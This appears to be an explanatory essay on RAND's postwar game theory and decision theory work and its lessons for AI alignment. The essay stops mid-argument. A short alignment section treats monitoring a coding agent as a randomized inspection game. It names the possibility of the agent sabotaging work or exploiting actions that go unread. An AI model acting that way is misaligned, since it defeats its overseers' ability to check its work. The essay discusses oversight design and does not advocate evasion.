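# Lessons from RAND for turning formal decision theory into usable alignment engineering

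## RAND, game theory and agent foundations: the background

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California. The US Army Air Forces set it up in 1946 to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the Second World War, and the Air Force paid for most of its work until the early 1960s. In those years RAND was the leading center for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its staff tried to turn that mathematics, and the related theory of how a single agent should choose, into advice about bombers, nuclear deterrence and war. Some artificial intelligence researchers now face a similar task. They have mathematical theories of how an ideally rational machine would choose, and these might inform the decisions of engineers who train and supervise real AI systems. RAND attempted this kind of translation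 early, for a client with money and urgent problems, and left a detailed record.

### Project RAND and the "science of warfare"

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during the war, expected its scientists to return to universities and industry once the war ended. He had reason to want to keep them. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives a good example of what scientists had achieved through operations research. British aircraft hunting submarines set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because a submarine usually had two minutes' warning and could dive that far in the time. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues saw in the combat data that a pilot could no longer locate a submarine that deep and would almost certainly miss it. The submarines worth attacking had little warning and were still at about 25 feet. The command changed the setting,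 and captured German crews came to believe that the British had a powerful new explosive.

In October 1945 Arnold met executives of the Douglas Aircraft Company and pledged $10 million to a group that would do such work in peacetime. By March 1946 "Project RAND" (for "research and development") was running as a separate division of Douglas, according to Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*. Its contract promised the Air Force "independent objective analyses". Levien (1968), a RAND researcher looking back after twenty years in *Projection of Scientific Evolution and Technical Progress*, thought this independence crucial. In Levien's account, Arnold wanted the scientists to look for problems as they saw them and did not limit them to those that military decision-makers had already framed.

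Managers at Douglas worried that housing the Air Force's advisers would hurt the company when it bid for aircraft contracts, and in May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit with the help of a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. By then it had more than two hundred professionals, including mathematicians, engineers, physicists, economists and psychologists. The game theorists were a small part of RAND. According to Hounshell, the missiles, electronics and aircraft departments together took 62 percent of the research budget in the first half of 1949, while mathematics took 12 percent, social science 11 and economics 6.

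RAND's *Our History* describes the founders as determined to develop a science of war. In 1947 John Williams, who headed the mathematics department, argued that wartime analysts' success with small, isolated pieces of the theory of warfare suggested treating the whole subject in the same way. The central concept was to be "military worth", a general measure of what a weapon or a plan contributes to winning. RAND's *New York Conference of Social Scientists* (1948) records verbatim the September 1947 meeting that began the organization's social science program. The mathematician Warren Weaver opened the meeting by asking how far one could have "useful quantitative indices for a gadget, a tactic or a strategy".

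RAND's own consultants disagreed about how far analysis should move beyond measurable data. At a planning meeting in December 1946, the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to what people could measure: the number of weapons, their physical effects, and the strength of the defenses. He held that results would become less reliable as an analysis moved further from such data. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician also trained as a philosopher, wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty that accounted for human behavior and circumstances. The group chose an approach closer to Helmer's.

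### The formal tools

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. It typically compares options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose an officer has to supply a cut-off garrison. The valley road will certainly get 60 tons through. The mountain road will get 100 tons through in good weather and nothing in bad, and the two are equally likely. If value is proportional to tonnage, the valley road is worth 60 and the mountain road ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, so the officer should take the valley road. But suppose the garrison will fall unless it receives at least 80 tons. If survival is worth 1 and defeat 0, the valley road scores 0 and the mountain road ½, so the officer should take the mountain road. The recommendation changes because someone has assigned different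 values to the outcomes, although the method is the same.

The weather doesn't depend on which road the officer chooses, but an enemy with one ambush party will put it where it expects the trucks. The probability of getting through then depends on what each side thinks the other will do, which is the kind of problem game theory deals with. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Game Theory*, a draft chapter for a RAND book on military planning, applied the term to any conflict in which two or more participants have different objectives. McKinsey (1952), in the RAND textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Games*, wrote that the question for each participant is how to maximize the expected gain.

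A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff function, which assigns each player a number for every outcome. Kahn and Mann used a variant of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The table gives the first player's winnings in dollars.

| | Second player shows heads | Second player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player shows heads | +2 | −1 |
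| First player shows tails | −1 | 0 |

The second player's winnings are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss.

The first player should not show the same face every time, because the opponent will notice. Suppose instead that the first player chooses at random, showing heads with probability *p*. If the opponent shows heads, the first player's expected winnings are 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. If the opponent shows tails, they are −*p*. A capable opponent will show whichever face makes these winnings lower. The first player therefore does best by making the two equal, at *p* = ¼, where both are −¼. Tossing a fair coin does worse, because the opponent can show tails every time and win 50 cents a round on average.

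Showing heads a quarter of the time is the first player's minimax strategy, the one that guarantees the best result against an opponent's best reply. The game is slightly unfair, and this strategy limits the first player's loss to 25 cents a round on average. The opponent's minimax strategy, which is also to show heads a quarter of the time, holds the first player to the same figure. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and later advised RAND, proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in two-person zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, provided the players may randomize. As the RAND analyst Norman Dalkey (1964) pointed out in *Games and Simulations*, a player can therefore announce a minimax strategy beforehand and expect to lose nothing by it, as long as the particular choice in each round stays hidden. However, a minimax strategy may not take advantage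 of an opponent's mistakes. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the minimax player still loses an average of 25 cents a round, while a player who spotted the mistake could show heads every time and win an average of 50 cents.

Many conflicts are not zero-sum, and for these the main concept is equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects, A and B, in separate cells and offer each the same bargain. Suppose that if both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one talks, that suspect goes free and the other serves the maximum of ten years. If both talk, each serves five years. The payoffs are as follows, with A's number first and each year in prison counting as −1.

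| | B stays silent | B talks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| A talks | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

If B stays silent, A does better by talking (0 against −1). If B talks, A still does better by talking (−5 against −10). The same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to talk, although both would prefer the outcome in which neither did. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anyone. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, and the definition doesn't help them choose between the two.

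American Heritage notes that the dilemma readily fits an arms race, with "build more" in place of "talk" and "stop building" in place of silence. This assumes that the United States and the Soviet Union have payoffs as two prisoners do. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who spent the summer of 1948 at RAND, later recalled that Helmer was uneasy about this assumption. Countries are not like people, Helmer said, so "in what sense do they have utility functions?" Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with the matter, and Helmer asked him for a written explanation. That assignment grew into *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), in which Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Williams persuaded RAND to hire economists and social scientists, partly so that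 they could study what nations value and give the mathematicians findings to base payoffs on.

### Game theory, systems analysis and war gaming

People often say RAND's "game theory" when they mean one of two other kinds of work. One was systems analysis, which Hoag (1956) defined in *An Introduction to Systems Analysis*, a talk to visiting Air Force officers, as the systematic examination of a problem of choice, with each step made explicit wherever possible. In practice, analysts compared whole alternative systems by cost and effect, often years ahead. Systems analysis grew out of wartime operations research, but its problems were harder. Blackett had combat records and an obvious criterion (the measure by which an analysis ranks the alternatives), which was the number of submarines damaged. An analyst planning a bomber force for the following decade has neither. *An Appreciation of Systems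 Analysis* lists the effects of looking further ahead, including more variables, compounding uncertainties and greater weight on how the enemy will react. People at RAND came to call the difficulty of saying exactly what an analysis should optimize the "specification problem". It troubled the organization from its first large systems analysis, Edwin Paxson's study of strategic bombing.

*Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) adopts a definition of a war game as a model of warfare without real forces. Players representing opposing sides make decisions as events unfold, and those decisions shape what happens next.

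The defense of two airfields shows how game theory, systems analysis and war gaming differ. A game theorist would list the ways of dividing the defending missiles and the attacking aircraft between the airfields, assign a payoff to every combination, and compute how each side should randomize. A systems analyst might ask whether to buy missiles at all, and compare their cost over ten years with that of concrete shelters or a base further from the enemy. In a war game, officers would play the two sides, and an attacker might try something nobody had listed.

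RAND's own vocabulary blurred these distinctions. Dalkey described a computer program called STROP as a "war game", though no person played it and its method was game theory. It paired 160 strategies for one side with 160 for the other, about 25,000 cases in two minutes, and discarded every strategy that some alternative beat or matched in all cases. Human judgment entered only in specifying the payoff function, because someone had to decide what counted as a better or worse result of a nuclear war. Dalkey called that specification "a crucial problem".

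### Alignment, agent foundations and the decisions at stake

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their designers and users intend, and to remain open to correction when they go wrong. Agent foundations is a branch of alignment in which researchers look for mathematical theories of goals, beliefs and choice for advanced AI agents. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to achieve some end, such as a program that writes and runs code for hours on a user's behalf. Researchers ask, for instance, how an agent should choose when another party can predict its choice, or under what conditions an agent with a goal would let its operators switch it off. They mostly use the tools described above, and most of their results are theorems about idealized agents.

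The engineers responsible for a coding agent have more immediate questions. They must decide what to reward during training, such as code that passes automatic tests or code that a human reviewer approves. They must choose what to test before release, and whether to include situations in which cheating would be easy and hard to detect. Once the agent is at work, they must choose what to monitor, because nobody can read everything it does. Someone must also decide whether the evidence is good enough to deploy it.

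Choosing a training reward is different from choosing a payoff function. In game theory, payoffs represent what a player wants, by definition. A training reward is a signal that an engineer uses to adjust a model's behavior, and the engineer still has to investigate what the trained model ends up pursuing, if it pursues anything consistently.

Monitoring comes closer to the coin game. If a person can read only a fraction of an agent's actions, it seems sensible to pick them at random, so that the agent cannot learn which ones will go unread, and a minimax calculation would give the right proportions. For the coin game, that calculation needed four payoffs, two moves for each player and an opponent who would exploit any mistake. For monitoring, the engineer would have to assign numerical losses to a missed act of sabotage and to an hour of a reviewer's time, list the kinds of misconduct open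 to the agent, and judge whether the agent is choosing strategically at all. When RAND's analysts advised the Air Force, they faced the same sort of gap between a theorem and something a decision-maker could use.

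## Zero-sum games: what RAND solved and why military use faded

Military planners rarely know what an enemy intends and must assume the enemy will learn something of their own plans. A minimax strategy handles both problems because it holds up against the enemy's best reply, even if the enemy knows its odds. Kahn and Mann asked readers to imagine a war college instructor whose lectures will fall into enemy hands. If every student learns the same fixed move, the enemy can prepare for it, even if each student fights only once. The instructor must therefore teach a rule for choosing at random. Some soldiers came to choose at random without the mathematics. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) describes British convoys in Malaya that faced either an assault or sniping. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade picked a hand to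 decide the convoy's formation.

Planners could also use game theory to find an optimum, as they could with their existing methods for fuel or spare parts. According to Dalkey, game theory was the first model that seemed suited to situations in which an opponent controls some of the variables.

### Dividing forces

RAND's mathematicians began with small problems of attack and defense. Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949), in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, looked for the best way to distribute forces when each side knows the other's strength but not its plan. Kahn and Mann worked through an example with unequal targets. A defender keeps two thirds of its aircraft at a main airfield and one third at a minor one, and has two antiaircraft missiles that never miss. The attacker sends two planes, and any plane that gets through destroys the whole airfield it attacks. The table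 gives the share of the defender's aircraft that survives.

| | Both planes attack the main field | One plane attacks each field | Both planes attack the minor field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both missiles at the main field | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One missile at each field | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Both missiles at the minor field | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The defender's minimax strategy is to use the three deployments, from top to bottom, with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. On average, 5/7 of the aircraft then survive, whatever the attacker does. The defender benefits from leaving the main airfield undefended one time in seven, although this looks silly. If the defender never did so, the attacker could safely send both planes to the minor field every time, and only 2/3 of the aircraft would survive.

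The difference between 5/7 and 2/3 is about five percentage points, and Kahn and Mann doubted that it was worth much trouble. A commander who suspected that the assumptions were wrong, or that the enemy could see where the missiles were, might do better to simply defend the main field.

They drew a more general point from the attacker's side. Under the minimax strategy, the attacker sends both planes to the main field only one time in seven. Yet giving up that option would lose the attacker 0.06 on average, exactly as much as giving up either of the more frequent options. The defender has to guard against this rare move, and the attacker benefits from those precautions when making the other moves.

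A decade later, Berkovitz and Dresher (1959) solved a game with many stages in *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*. At each stage, both sides divide their aircraft among attacking the enemy's air force, defending against such attacks and supporting troops on the ground. Only ground support adds to the payoff, but a side that neglects the other tasks will have fewer planes to support its troops later.

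### When to fire

Many early RAND papers dealt with duels because the urgent problem of the late 1940s was how to stop a bomber carrying an atomic bomb. In *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, Bellman and Blackwell (1949) studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires back intermittently. O'Neill explains that one atomic bomber could do so much damage that analysts considered only the probability of destroying it and ignored whether the fighter survived. The fighter's side wanted to maximize that probability and the bomber's side wanted to minimize it, so a zero-sum game was a reasonable description.

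In Kahn and Mann's basic duel, A and B walk toward each other with one bullet each. Their accuracy rises steadily from zero at the start to certainty when they meet, so a duelist who fires after 30 percent of the walk hits with probability 0.3. Each can hear the other's shot, so if A fires and misses, B will keep walking until a hit is certain, and A will die. If the first shot comes after a fraction *x* of the walk, A survives with probability *x* if A fired it and 1 − *x* if B did.

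If A plans to fire at 0.3, A survives 30 percent of the time. If A plans to wait until 0.7, B can fire just before that, and A again survives only about 30 percent of the time. The risks of firing too early and waiting too long balance at *x* = ½. Each duelist can guarantee an even chance of survival by firing at that point, and neither needs to randomize.

The answer changes if the guns are silent. A can no longer wait safely for a certain hit, because A doesn't know whether B has already fired. A fixed plan to fire halfway also fails. If B follows it, A can fire at 0.4 and hit 40 percent of the time. B gets a shot only if A misses, and then hits half the time, so B's overall chance of a hit is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. In the solution, each duelist fires at a random point after the first third of the walk, with probability density 1/(4*x*³). Five shots in eight come before the halfway point.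 Some have to come late, because otherwise the opponent could safely hold fire until a hit was certain.

In the late 1950s RAND analysts applied similar reasoning to the first intercontinental missiles, which crews had to bring out of protective silos and prepare before launch, leaving them more vulnerable. In the model, the defender chose when to fire the missiles, the attacker chose when its warheads would arrive, and the payoff was the number of missiles launched. By 1962 the United States had begun to deploy missiles that fired directly from their silos, and the problem lost some of its relevance.

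Kahn and Mann had warned about such changes. In one of their examples, a trader gains an average of two thirds of a coconut per exchange over repeated exchanges because the other party's canoe holds only three coconuts. If the other party arrives with four, the trader loses two thirds of a coconut. Players of a parlor game accept its rules, but one side in a real conflict may change them, as the other party could by building a bigger canoe.

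### When the aim is ruin

A strategy can also fail because the players want something different from what the payoffs measure. Kahn and Mann showed this with a coin game. The first player wins $2 if both coins show heads, wins nothing if both show tails, and loses $1 if they don't match. By showing heads a quarter of the time, the first player can hold the average loss to 25 cents a round. But if each player starts with $2 and they play until one is bankrupt, each player's goal is to bankrupt the other, and the average loss per round doesn't measure that.

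If both players keep their old minimax strategies, the first player wins $2 with probability 1/16, loses $1 with probability 6/16, and otherwise breaks even. The first player therefore loses six of every seven rounds in which money changes hands, and goes bankrupt about 82 percent of the time.

The opponent can do much better by showing tails almost always. Against tails, the first player loses a dollar by showing heads and gains nothing by showing tails. The first player wins only when both show heads. Suppose the opponent shows heads once in a hundred rounds, at random, and the first player shows heads with probability *q*. The first player wins with probability 0.01*q*, and money changes hands with probability 0.01 + 0.99*q*. For any *q*, the first player has at most a 1 percent chance of winning a round in which money changes hands. To survive, the first player must win at least one such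 round before losing two, which has a probability below 2 percent. Showing tails every time doesn't help, because the first player then loses a dollar whenever the opponent shows heads.

Against a first player who always shows tails, the opponent's new strategy earns about a cent a round, far less than the 25 cents that the minimax strategy guarantees. The opponent accepts lower average winnings in return for near-certain victory. The moves and payments are the same as before, but the old strategy no longer protects the first player because the players now want to bankrupt each other.

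Game theory can also handle the game of ruin, once someone has specified it. The danger is that a planner will optimize the average exchange of aircraft while the enemy is trying to exhaust the whole force. Kahn and Mann's rough rule for such contests was that the side with the advantage should keep fluctuations small and the side at a disadvantage should make them large.

### Why enthusiasm died

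Dalkey reported that by 1964 military work on game theory at RAND had shrunk to "a trickle". One of the two main reasons was that solutions to games with interesting military content were extremely hard to compute, even when the games had few variables. When both sides could attack and defend, finding a solution seemed "utterly hopeless", even on the best machines available.

The other reason military use faded was that most military conflicts are not zero-sum. Tactical battles may come close, but a nuclear war can be disastrous for both sides. RAND researchers had run a prisoner's dilemma experiment with real players, and the economist Thomas Schelling was developing ideas about conflicts in which enemies share some interests. Neither line of work gave planners anything like the minimax guarantee. Dalkey objected that solutions to non-zero-sum games usually required some form of cooperation,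 which seemed out of place in a theory of war.

Faster computers could relieve the first problem but not the second, because if the payoffs misrepresent what the two sides want, the computed strategy will be wrong no matter how quickly it is found.

At least one success came in the same year. O'Neill describes a secret study by Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, on how to make a nuclear war less destructive. Kent's group used Prim-Read theory to examine a large antimissile system. In this model, the defender divides interceptors among targets and plans when to fire them, and the attacker sees all this before dividing its warheads. Some ways of placing the interceptors are best no matter how many warheads the attacker has, so the defender does not need to know that number.

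Kent's group found that an enemy could cancel the benefit of the defenses by adding warheads, for less than the defender would spend on the extra interceptors. O'Neill thinks the study strengthened the case for limits on such defenses, which the two powers accepted in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He considers the assumption that the attacker knows the defender's firing plan the most questionable part of the analysis. But that assumption spared Kent's group from having to recommend randomized strategies, which were foreign to most operations researchers. Kent also knew the mathematics and had the authority to use it, a combination that O'Neill suspects was missing in other cases.

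### Dalkey's model family

Dalkey thought the pessimism had gone too far. He proposed a model family, in which a simple game searches many possible plans and more detailed models check the most promising ones. A detailed simulation can follow bombers through refueling, losses and bad timing, but analysts can run only a few cases and may never try the enemy plan that matters. A small game can cover thousands of plans because it omits nearly all of that detail.

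RAND's experimental family had three members. Dalkey (1965), in *Families of Models*, gave their running times.

| Model | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| STROP | Calculates the result of one pair of war plans, each a division of missiles and bombers among types of target | About 1/100 of a second |
| STRIP | Simulates a pair of plans by region, in half-hour steps | About 6 seconds |
| STRAP | Turns a plan into a launch schedule for every missile and bomber, with fuel and tanker limits | About 4 hours |

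In its early test, STROP compared 160 strategies for each side, and no more than six survived on either side. Later tests used 168 strategies for each side, or about 28,000 potential wars, and typically left about seven. STRIP would have needed roughly two days to simulate all 28,000, but it could run the remaining few dozen pairs in minutes. If results from the detailed models contradicted STROP's, analysts could change STROP and run it again.

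Computing time still limited the search. Dalkey's group wanted to extend STROP to cover which weapons each side should buy, as well as how to use them. A complete search would have taken a computer about five years. The group expected to cut this to five or six hours by searching only near plans that had already done well, at the risk of missing a better plan elsewhere.

Dalkey treated the simple game's results as hypotheses. Nobody could test them in a real nuclear war, and he distrusted maneuvers as imitations of war. Detailed simulation could at least show whether some omitted detail, such as a shortage of tankers, would spoil a plan. But if all three models shared a mistaken assumption about what the Soviet Union wanted, their agreement would prove little. His 1965 paper gives results only for STROP, so it does not show how often the detailed models overturned STROP's results.

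### A stable nuclear war

Dalkey's own work on payoffs shows how much could depend on such an assumption. Analysts often summarized a nuclear war between two sides, Blue and Red, in a small table. Each side attacks either the other's weapons (counterforce) or its cities and other valued targets (countervalue). Neither can destroy enough of the other's weapons to save itself. Blue's payoff comes first, W stands for a win, and −∞ means damage beyond recovery.

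| | Red: counterforce | Red: countervalue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue: counterforce | 0, 0 | −∞, W |
| Blue: countervalue | W, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |

If Red attacks weapons, Blue does better by attacking cities (countervalue). If Red attacks cities, Blue's choice makes no difference. The same holds for Red, so both attack cities and both are destroyed. Some analysts took this as evidence that nuclear war was irrational and so unlikely. Others used it to argue that any such war would end in mutual destruction.

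Dalkey (1964), in *Solvable Nuclear War Models*, allowed each side to split its missiles between the two kinds of target and gave it a new payoff function. Blue's payoff was

*P*ᴮ = *D*ᴿ − *D*ᴮ − *A* / (*C*ᴮ − *D*ᴮ)

where *D*ᴿ and *D*ᴮ are the damage to Red's and Blue's valued targets, *C*ᴮ is the critical level at which Blue has lost the war whatever happens to Red, and *A* is a scaling constant. As Blue's damage approaches the critical level, the last term grows without limit. Dalkey called this the assumption of "increasing concern". He set the critical level at 100 targets and *A* at 1,000. With no damage, Blue would then accept the loss of one more target in exchange for about 1.1 of Red's. With 87 targets gone, it would demand about seven.

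Each side had 150 missiles. A missile aimed at a city always destroyed it, while one aimed at an enemy missile destroyed it 20 percent of the time. If both sides fired everything at cities, both sides' losses would exceed the critical level. But Dalkey found an equilibrium in which each side aims 37.5 percent of its missiles at the other's missiles. Each loses 87 targets and stays below the critical level. If Blue moved more missiles to Red's cities, more of Red's missiles would survive to hit Blue, when further losses would matter most to Blue. Without the increasing-concern term, the game had either no equilibrium or one with unacceptable damage to both sides.

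Dalkey warned against taking this result too seriously. The payoff function was "probably a vast oversimplification of national aims", and its formula was one of infinitely many with the same general shape. Nobody had shown that governments had critical levels, or that their concern increased in this way.

Dalkey also examined the opposite assumption, that concern decreases near the critical level. This seemed just as sensible, since a country that is nearly destroyed may care little about losing one or two more targets. Yet it implied that both sides could gain by moving to a higher level of mutual damage, even past the critical level. Dalkey thought this made the assumption unreasonable for war, though perhaps not for a natural disaster. The existence of a stable outcome therefore depended on how concern changed near the critical level, which nobody had measured. He admitted that the literature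 on military policy could not settle the question, particularly for Soviet values.

In 1965 Dalkey tried using the difference in damage between the two sides as a simple zero-sum payoff in STROP. The resulting allocations were almost the same as those from the increasing-concern formula, which was somewhat reassuring. However, he added that this held only away from the most extreme levels of damage, where the choice between the two assumptions matters most.

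### Insight and vocabulary

Kahn and Mann never expected many numerical answers from game theory. They wrote in 1957 that its insights "dwarfed" its applications to real problems, and that studying the limits of the mathematics would curb their ambitions. They also valued the theory's vocabulary, which they thought was more precise than the social sciences' vocabulary. An analyst who knew the difference between a strategy and a single move, or between a zero-sum conflict and other kinds, could frame a question better even without solving a game.

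The airfield and coin examples support them up to a point. Even a planner who trusts none of the numbers can learn from the first why a rarely used option matters, and from the second why the objective needs checking. It is harder to show that military thinking improved as a result. Blackett, the physicist behind the wartime work on depth charges, judged in 1961 that game theory's influence had been "almost wholly detrimental". O'Neill considers it a myth that the theory shaped nuclear strategy, and he points out that looking at a conflict from the enemy's side must be as old as war. He also cites Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found after leaving RAND. Brennan estimated in 1965 that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelves, and that the pages discussing any game theory concept "could be counted on one hand".

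## Two experiments that tested the theory on people

A minimax strategy protects a player whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't have to predict the opponent's behavior. In games that are not zero-sum, a player who relies on that guarantee may do much worse than if both players cooperated, and doing better depends on how the other player will act. One view was that rational players would settle on an equilibrium, and two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested it in January 1950. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, challenged the theory of how a single person should choose when nobody knows the odds.

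### A hundred rounds for pennies

Flood and Dresher designed a game whose only equilibrium was a poor result for both players. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, notes that this made it a demanding test, because the players could earn much more by departing from the predicted equilibrium. Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department, played 100 rounds and could communicate only through their moves. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first, and uses the later labels "cooperate" and "defect".

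| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

This is a lopsided prisoner's dilemma. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners later to explain the game to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In any round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect in all 100 rounds, Alchian earns nothing and Williams 50 cents, whereas if both always cooperate, Alchian earns 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

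Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. They both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14, according to CooperToons' *John Nash*, an illustrated essay on game theory. So Alchian cooperated alone in 8 rounds and Williams alone in 18. These counts give earnings of 40 cents for Alchian and 65 cents for Williams, which match the totals in Roth's history.

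Each player kept a log of comments. Alchian began by expecting both to defect, while Williams hoped Alchian was bright enough to see the value of cooperating. In the first round Williams cooperated, Alchian defected, and Alchian wrote "What is he doing?!!" When the same thing happened again, Alchian wondered whether Williams was choosing at random ("Trying mixed?"). Alchian first cooperated in round 5, but Williams defected in that round, and Alchian wrote "Perverse!"

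After about ten rounds they cooperated most of the time, but Alchian kept defecting now and then, and Williams usually punished him in the next round. Williams called Alchian "a shady character" and complained, "He can't stand success." Alchian wrote of Williams, "He won't share," and "He'll punish me for trying!" In *fairness vs goodness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky interprets the log as a dispute over fairness, in which Alchian thought cooperation should bring both players about the same total, while Williams wanted the largest joint total.

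Alchian and Williams were arguing over how to split the gains from cooperating. If Williams had always cooperated and Alchian had defected in one round out of five, each would have earned 60 cents, which is 20 cents more than Alchian actually earned and 5 cents less than Williams did. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned $1.50 between them. They actually earned $1.05, so the dispute cost them 45 cents, but they still made more than twice the 50 cents they would have earned together at the equilibrium.

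A defender of the theory can say that Alchian cared about equal totals as well as money, so the table did not give his true payoffs. That may be right, but a planner who had only the table still could not predict the play. And if the analyst works out the payoffs afterwards from the moves, the theory can fit almost any result.

### Nash's objection

John Nash, after whom this kind of equilibrium is named, raised a different objection in a comment that Flood and Dresher published with their results. He argued that the players had played "one large multimove game" rather than 100 separate games. A strategy in such a game is a complete plan that includes reactions to the other player's earlier moves.

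Strictly, this does not change the prediction. In round 100 nobody can retaliate, so both players should defect. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they should defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash accepted that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium, but he pointed out that another pair of strategies was very close to one, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

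If Alchian follows this plan, Williams does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns him one cent more than the dollar he would get from constant cooperation. Alchian could gain only half a cent by doing the same to Williams, so neither has much reason to break the arrangement early.

Nash added that the plan becomes an exact equilibrium if the players don't know when the game will end. Suppose each round has a probability *p* of being followed by another. Williams can expect 1/(1 − *p*) cents from constant cooperation. Defecting brings him 2 cents now and half a cent in each later round, for an expected total of 2 + ½*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is ⅔ or more. For Alchian, the same calculation gives a threshold of ½.

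Nash thought that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason back reliably from the end, so the players would behave roughly as if the end were unknown, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness" near the finish. This fits the log quite well. Both players cooperated from round 83 to round 98, and Alchian defected in round 99. (Accounts differ on whether Williams defected in round 100.)

Nash's objection explains why people might cooperate, but it only partly restores the original prediction. When the end is unknown and *p* is high enough, constant cooperation, constant defection, and the arrangement that would have earned each player 60 cents are all equilibria. The theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach, and Alchian and Williams spent much of the game fighting over that. Nash was also surprised at how inefficient they had been, and wrote that "One would have thought them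 more rational."

After reading Nash's comment, Flood and Dresher still thought the result counted against the idea that people tend to play equilibrium strategies. They preferred a principle of splitting the difference. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested that people start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

The experiment used only one pair of players and stakes of a few pennies, so it could not settle the matter. Nash proposed a cleaner test, in which players would change partners and learn nothing about the others' choices until the end. Some later experiments with repeated play found little cooperation and others found much more, a difference that Lave (1960) attributed to technique in the RAND paper *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 successive games of ten rounds each.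 According to *The possibility of co-operation*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, players typically cooperated until one defected, and cooperation then ended for the rest of the game. This pattern is close to what Nash expected and far from ten rounds of defection.

### Ellsberg's urn

Alchian and Williams knew every payoff but had trouble predicting each other. Ellsberg's problem has no opponent. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball and win $100 if its color matches your bet.

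| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People choose first between A and B, and then between C and D. Many choose A, which gives a known chance of one in three, and D, which gives a known chance of two in three.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If the probabilities of the three colors are *r*, *b* and *y*, someone who maximizes expected utility prefers A to B only if *r* is greater than *b*. They prefer D to C only if *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, which means that *b* is greater than *r*. Caution about money can't explain the contradiction, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who prefers more money should choose the bet more likely to win.

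These choices violate the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if assigning a probability to every event and maximizing expected utility. This appealed to people planning for events with no track record, because it meant that a consistent chooser could always assign those events a probability.

The common choices break Savage's second axiom, the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same result when some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and C and D both pay $100. If you cover the yellow column, C looks the same as A and D the same as B, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

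In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called situations like the urn "ambiguous" and offered a rule that fits the choices, in which people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Suppose someone's best estimate is that black and yellow are equally likely. They give this estimate three quarters of the weight and give one quarter to the worst possible mixture of balls for each bet. Bet B then counts as a 25 percent chance of winning, against 33 percent for A. Bet C counts as 58 percent, against 67 percent for D, so the rule picks A and D.

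### A mistake, or a poor axiom?

One reading is that people who choose A and D have made a mistake, like an arithmetic error, and should correct it once they see it. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, gave an argument for this in 1961. Suppose you prefer A to B and D to C, and Raiffa offers you a choice of two deals that depend on a coin toss. The first gives you A on heads and D on tails. The second gives you B on heads and C on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, you would rather have the first deal. Yet for a ball of any color, each deal wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both deals therefore give you an even chance of $100, but you seem to prefer the first.

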